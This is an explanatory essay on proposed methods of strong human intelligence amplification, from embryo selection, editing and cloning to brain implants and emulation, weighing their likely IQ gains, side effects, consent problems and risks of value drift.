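Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence would add about *m* × √(*R*²/2) × 15 IQ points. Here *m* is how many standard deviations the best of a group usually stands above the group's average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *R*² is the share of the variation in people's intelligence that the score explains, and the formula halves it because the genetic variance among a couple's embryos is half that among unrelated people. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains 12 percent, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add 1.54 × √0.06 × 15, or 5.7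 points.

The true gain is probably lower, because part of a score's predictive power comes from family advantages that all of a couple's embryos share. If half of the 12 percent is lost when comparing siblings, the gain falls to 4.0 points. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that this is why companies need to test their scores on pairs of siblings.

Estimates of the gain vary mainly because researchers made different assumptions about the score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos might add up to 11.5 IQ points if the score explained half of all variation in intelligence. They still expected embryo selection alone to have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years.

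In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos from real people's genomes and ranked them with the polygenic scores available at the time. Choosing the top-scoring embryo of five gained about 2.5 IQ points. They also tested a score for height on 28 large families with grown children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. The families averaged ten children, so a random pick would have found the tallest child in about three.

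The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos could add at most about 6 IQ points. An earlier study of siblings estimated that common genetic variants explain 14 percent of the variation in IQ scores within families, which is the most that a polygenic score using only those variants could explain.

Nucleus Genomics, the company with the 14.3-point figure, released its newest model in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the model's score explains about 19 percent of the variation in ability between siblings. The table shows the formula's result for each of these scores.

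| Score | Share explained | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in 2022 | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Cited by Benson-Tilsen | 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| The Infinitesimal's upper limit | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

### What the companies are selling

Nucleus's 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Its own technical paper says choosing the best embryo over an average one is worth half that, which agrees with the formula. The Infinitesimal had already objected to comparisons between the best and worst embryos, because parents without a score would pick at random, not choose the worst.

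The 19 percent also includes a correction for measurement error. Nucleus tested its score against a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and people's results on that test vary a good deal from one sitting to the next. Correcting for this is fair in principle, since genes affect a person's ability and not luck on the day. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the uncorrected share is about 11 percent and the gain from ten embryos is 5.5 points. The same correction would raise The Infinitesimal's 14 percent to about 23 percent, so Nucleus's claim does not exceed what common variants could explain.

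Even if the claim is right, the score only weakly predicts any one child's intelligence. Choosing the sibling with the higher score would identify the more intelligent of two about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

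Parents can nonetheless buy embryo tests that predict intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus offers predictions of height, eye color and intelligence alongside tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Nucleus's embryo service cost $5,999 in 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. A full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection typically costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*.

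Real couples would gain less than the table suggests, because some embryos fail to implant and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models these losses for two real groups of IVF patients. The gain from a 2016 score falls from about 3 points, when the best of ten embryos is always born, to between 0.4 and 0.7. Parents who also select for height or health give up some of the gain in intelligence. Scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, according to the Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

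The first baby selected by polygenic score was born in 2020, so nobody has yet measured the adult IQ of a child selected this way. A trial would need only about 70 children per group to detect a gain of 7 points, but parents would have to let researchers assign their embryos at random, and researchers would then have to wait nearly two decades to test the children as adults.

With Nucleus's score, choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 14 points, only twice as much as choosing the best of ten, because it is harder to improve on an embryo that is already excellent.

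### From five points to fifty

Benson-Tilsen wants to get past this limit by building an embryo with far more favorable variants than any couple would produce by chance. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations, and he thinks other methods could raise it by 10.

A score that explains 12 percent of the variation in intelligence has a correlation with intelligence of √0.12, or 0.35. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to a third, so raising the score by one standard deviation adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ, or 5 points, and raising it by 10 adds 50. The same 10 standard deviations would add 33 points with the 4.9 percent score in the table and 65 with Nucleus's 19 percent score.

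A gain of 50 points would take an average child to an IQ of 150, well short of 205. Parents who could otherwise expect a child with an IQ of 130 could expect one with about 180. If the children's IQs varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 12 points (an assumed number), about 1 in 54 children in the 180 group would reach 205, compared with about 1 in 440,000 in the 150 group. Producing many children with IQs of 205 or more would therefore take exceptional parents, a better score or about 20 standard deviations of selection.

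Several methods might produce the change.

- Repeated embryo selection, which EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces to Carl Shulman in 2009, would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, use those to make new embryos, and select again. It would take at least nine rounds of choosing the best of ten. Human generations would need over 200 years for that, but a laboratory might do it much faster.
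- Selection of chromosomes would choose the best copy of each chromosome separately. If all 23 mattered equally, choosing the best of ten complete sets would improve a set by 1.54 standard deviations, while choosing the best of ten copies of each chromosome would improve it by 1.54 × √23, or 7.4. The second method gains more because the good and bad chromosomes in a complete set mostly cancel out.
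- Repeated selection during meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's DNA to make eggs and sperm, would avoid making embryos at every step. Benson-Tilsen guesses that it could provide more than 10 standard deviations for about $100,000 in a few months, once somebody learns to induce meiosis in cells that go on growing in a dish.
- Editing would rewrite the unfavorable variants directly.

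MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced work by Shulman and Bostrom, suggested that repeated embryo selection might be the only way of augmenting people, apart from brain emulation, that could substantially change the odds of getting friendly AI first. It added that nobody knew whether the odds would improve or worsen.

### Why editing is harder than selecting

The largest effect in a 2015 genetic study of intelligence was about half an IQ point. Gwern pointed out in *Embryo editing* that changing that one variant could add as much as embryo selection did at the time, and that an editor could then change others. At half a point each, a gain of 50 points would take about 100 edits. But the largest effect in a study is usually an overestimate, and most variants have much smaller effects. At a tenth of a point each, the same gain would take about 500 edits.

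Someone editing genes also has to know which variants to change. A variant may predict intelligence only because people usually inherit it together with a neighbouring one that affects intelligence, so changing the first would have no effect. Selection avoids this problem because it picks long stretches of DNA that contain both.

The only publicly known children with edited genomes were born in China in 2018 and 2019, after the scientist He Jiankui tried to disable a single gene to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-selection company Herasight says that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away". His company profits from selection, so he has some reason to play down editing, but opponents also think people overestimate how close it is.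 Katie Hasson, writing for the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), objected in July that press coverage made genetically modified babies seem imminent.

### The unsolved problem of epigenetic state

Whichever method produces the DNA, the cell also needs the right epigenetic state to grow into a healthy baby. This state consists of the chemical marks and packaging that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have marks that ordinary cells lack. For some genes, an embryo needs the mother's copy to be active and the father's silent, and for others the reverse. Cells that have spent months in a dish often lose such marks, and an embryo with the wrong ones may die or develop a serious disease.

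Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. Researchers don't fully understand which state a healthy embryo needs or how to put a laboratory-grown cell into it. He suggests avoiding part of the problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already have the right marks.

Fertility companies have their own reason to solve the problem, because many infertile people would like eggs made from their own cells. City News Service reports that Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. The work is at an early stage.

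Cloning would not need a polygenic score. Gwern estimates that copying the most able people alive would produce children 3 to 4 standard deviations above average. The children would score lower than the originals, because part of any genius's ability comes from luck and upbringing. If genes explain 70 percent of the variation in IQ, clones of someone at 180 would average 100 + 0.7 × 80, or 156. Cloning would also let the organisers choose a donor whose character they knew, although identical twins often differ considerably in personality. Human cloning is illegal in many countries, and nobody is known to have done it.

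### Genomes outside the range anyone has studied

Researchers build polygenic scores using data from living people, few of whom are more than 4 standard deviations above average on any given score. Among the roughly 110 billion people who have ever lived, the highest score was probably less than 7 standard deviations above average. An embryo at 10 standard deviations would have a combination of variants that has never existed. The arithmetic assumes that each variant would still add as much as it does in ordinary people.

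Suppose each standard deviation of the score adds 5 points up to +3, but beyond that each one adds 10 percent less than the one before. Ten standard deviations would then add 38 points, not 50. Researchers could easily miss these shrinking gains, since a study of a million people would include only about 1,350 people above +3 and 32 above +4.

There is still good reason to expect large gains. The score measures only part of the genetic influence on intelligence, so a child 10 standard deviations above average on the score would be only about 3.3 above average in intelligence. That is an IQ of about 150, which millions of people already have. Predicting a child 7 standard deviations above average in intelligence itself is a much bigger extrapolation.

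Livestock breeding supports both the hope and the worry. Breeders have pushed many traits far beyond their original range. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, but many have weak legs or failing hearts. The Infinitesimal warns against relying on evidence from farm animals, because farmers can control an animal's environment in ways nobody can control a child's. Gwern, who is much more enthusiastic, also lists the effects of increases of many standard deviations as unclear.

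### Genes that affect several traits

The same variant can affect intelligence, personality and the risk of illness. A genetic correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the genetic influences on two traits overlap. If both traits are equally heritable, selection for intelligence should change the other trait by roughly the gain in intelligence times the genetic correlation. The table applies this rule to correlations listed in The Infinitesimal and gives the changes in standard deviations.

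| Trait | Genetic correlation with IQ | Change with a gain of 5.7 points | Change with a gain of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.83 |
| Extraversion | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Agreeableness | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Tendency to autism | 0.21 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Tendency to anorexia | 0.06 | +0.02 | +0.20 |

Choosing among ten embryos would change other traits too little for any family to notice, but the changes that come with a gain of 50 IQ points would matter. If 2 percent of people now have an autism diagnosis, a rise of 0.70 standard deviations in the underlying tendency would raise that to about 9 percent. A fall of 0.33 standard deviations in agreeableness would nearly triple the share of people more than three standard deviations below today's average. Most of the augmented children would still be about as kind as other people.

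These figures are rough and could be too high. Anglim and colleagues found that clever people are no less agreeable than others, so the genetic correlation of −0.10 may partly reflect which families carry the variants rather than what the variants do. Genetic correlations are often weaker within families. Selecting for educational attainment could have different side effects. The Infinitesimal calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for this trait could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4.

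Selectors could counteract known side effects by scoring embryos on several traits. With accurate scores for both intelligence and conscientiousness, holding conscientiousness constant would reduce the gain in intelligence by only about 3 percent, because the two traits are weakly correlated (√(1 − 0.25²) is 0.97). But scores for personality are poor, and selectors can hold constant only the traits that researchers have measured. No genetic study has measured how people behave when they could take power without getting caught. Parents may also want to select for other traits, and some would choose ambition over kindness.

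### A child who never had other goals

A child with selected or edited genes has no earlier goals to lose. Her goals will depend on her genes, family, friends and experiences, as everyone's do. Researchers could compare her goals with those of unaugmented siblings raised in the same home, but this would take about 20 years, and parents could not undo the change if they disliked the result.

A genetically enhanced child's long childhood has an advantage too. Her parents and teachers would know her for two decades before anyone gave her a dangerous job, far longer than any drug trial lasts. Even a brilliant four-year-old has to learn to share, and they would have most of their influence while she was still young enough to need them.

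Consent is a harder problem. Benson-Tilsen lists the baby's inability to consent as a drawback of intervening before birth, and answers that the parents could also give the baby genes for exceptional health and sanity. That would make the change more likely to be good for the baby, but the baby still would not have consented to it.

No child agrees to her genes or her schooling, so lack of consent can't by itself rule augmentation out. A child has a weaker complaint about being selected as an embryo than about being edited. If her parents had selected a different embryo, she would never have existed, so it is hard to explain how their choice wronged her, a puzzle Parfit made famous. If they edited the embryo that became her, she can more plausibly complain that they changed her.

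The purpose of an augmentation may matter more to a child than the augmentation itself. A girl who learns that her parents wanted her to become a researcher and save the world could feel that she owes them that career. If augmented children were free to choose, many would become musicians or dentists. If one in ten chose to work on alignment, a team of 100 would require 1,000 children. Planners who counted on getting that team from fewer children would be tempted to put pressure on them.

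### Changing an adult brain

Adults can consent, and they can start work much sooner. In principle, doctors could edit favorable variants into an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen gives three reasons to doubt that this will achieve much. Doctors have no good way to get an editor into most of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Editors damage DNA, and the risk grows with each edit. And many of the genes that matter had their effect in the womb or in childhood.

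He puts the optimistic ceiling at 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. An example with invented figures shows why the effect shrinks in adults. Suppose a set of edits would add 100 points in an embryo, but the editor reaches only half of an adult's neurons, and only 40 percent of the effect comes from genes that still matter in adulthood. If these losses simply multiply, the adult gains 20 points.

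Medicine is still far from this. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor made for his rare mutation, but it corrected only a single letter of DNA in the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain.

Unlike a child, an edited adult already has goals that could drift. Variants that affect personality as well as intelligence might change both, though perhaps less than in an embryo, because her personality has already formed. She also could not stop the treatment the way she could stop taking a pill. Raising her intelligence in slow steps would be hard too, because the viruses doctors use to deliver genes usually provoke immunity, which makes a second dose difficult.

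Another idea is closer to a drug. A few signalling molecules can switch on whole networks of genes, as hormones do, and Benson-Tilsen hopes that some of them might restore a child's capacity for learning or make more of the brain good at solving problems. He says he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense. An adult's brain may have permanently lost the connections that a child's brain could have used. The treatment might also change people's goals, since the hormones that drive puberty greatly change what people want.

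Surgeons might instead add neurons. Benson-Tilsen imagines transplanting more than 100 million, about 0.1 percent of the number already in the brain. Nobody can grow good enough neurons in a dish, transplanted neurons might not connect properly, and thinking may depend more on long-distance connections than on the number of cells.

### Connecting brains with electrodes

An implant could link a brain to a computer, but nobody knows what the computer should do. Programmers cannot, for example, write code that would make someone a better philosopher. Benson-Tilsen therefore prefers to connect neurons to other neurons, which can already organise themselves.

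His main proposal is to add connections between distant parts of the same brain. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, so such connections probably matter for intelligence. Nerve fibres are slower and bulkier than metal wires or optical fibre. An implant could read signals in one region and pass them to another much faster than the brain can.

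He estimates that this would need over a million connections to have a major effect, while implants in 2024 had fewer than 10,000. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take nearly 50 years, though companies such as Neuralink may move faster than academic laboratories did.

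Electrodes kill more neurons than they record. That may be acceptable for a paralysed patient who wants to move a cursor, but a million electrodes could do more harm than good. They also transmit in only one direction, whereas natural connections between neurons carry signals both ways, which may be essential for learning.

Linking two people's brains might need only a hundredth as many connections. Each person could access some of the other's thoughts before they were put into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is worth trying and may soon be feasible, but he sees no clear reason why it would make the pair much better at hard philosophical problems. He also mentions connecting a person to brain tissue grown in a vat. If someone learned to grow tissue that thinks, it could be made as large as anyone liked.

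An implant could change goals directly if it reached the regions that control motivation. Electrodes that relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease have made some patients manic or impulsive. Two people whose brains were connected might start to share wants as well as ideas, and it would be hard to say whose goals they should keep. Switching an implant off should reverse part of the effect, but a brain that had adapted to it over years would not simply return to its earlier state.

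### Stimulation, training and tools

Benson-Tilsen expects little from methods that do not change the brain's structure. He writes that magnetic stimulation might sometimes remove whatever stops people from thinking at their best, but probably would not improve their best thinking.

He takes mental and social tools more seriously. The practice of mathematical proof made people better at thinking, and so did good research groups. But nobody can observe thinking closely enough to see why a technique works, so techniques are hard to improve, and one that helps one group may fail in another. These methods probably carry the least risk of changing people's goals, since people can examine an argument or a habit before adopting it, although a close-knit group can also change its members' values.

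### Brain emulation

Brain emulation offers the largest possible gain and the largest risk. Programmers could give a simulated brain more hardware than any skull could hold, and test changes on copies of it.

In late 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Even a perfect wiring diagram would not be enough to emulate a brain, because it does not show how the neurons behave. Benson-Tilsen says researchers partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take more than five seconds, and that the most important kinds of thinking require these slower processes. An emulation that lacked them might recognise a face but be unable to learn anything new.

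A reader commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* thought brain emulation was closer than Benson-Tilsen suggested, because users of the prediction site Manifold gave it a 48 percent chance by 2039. Another reader replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, since bettors have to wait years for their money.

Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift is much more likely with emulation because the other methods he considers change part of a working human brain, while an emulation has to recreate everything, including whatever makes people care about one another. Much of that depends on structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These structures vary more in their biology than the cortex does, so modeling them accurately would take much more work.

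A rushed project could therefore get an emulation's reasoning right before its motives. Engineers would fill the gaps in their knowledge by trying things until the emulation worked, and the easiest thing to notice would be whether it could solve problems. If two versions did equally well on every test of reasoning but only one had a normal capacity for guilt, the engineers would have no reason to prefer that one unless they also tested for guilt.

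Partial success with brain emulation could also lead to dangerous AI. A team that worked out how the cortex learns, but could not yet reproduce a whole person, would have found a powerful new way to build AI. Other developers could use it without copying anyone's values, which would defeat the purpose of augmentation even if the team stopped there. A halt on AI development would therefore have to cover emulation research too.

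Emulations would be easier to test than people in one respect. Researchers could run the same mind with and without a change, ask both versions the same questions, then reset them and repeat the test without either remembering it. They could also compare an unmodified emulation with the person it came from, if that person had survived the scan. But the ability to copy emulations would also let people put a thousand copies to work on research, and every copy would have any flaw the tests had missed.
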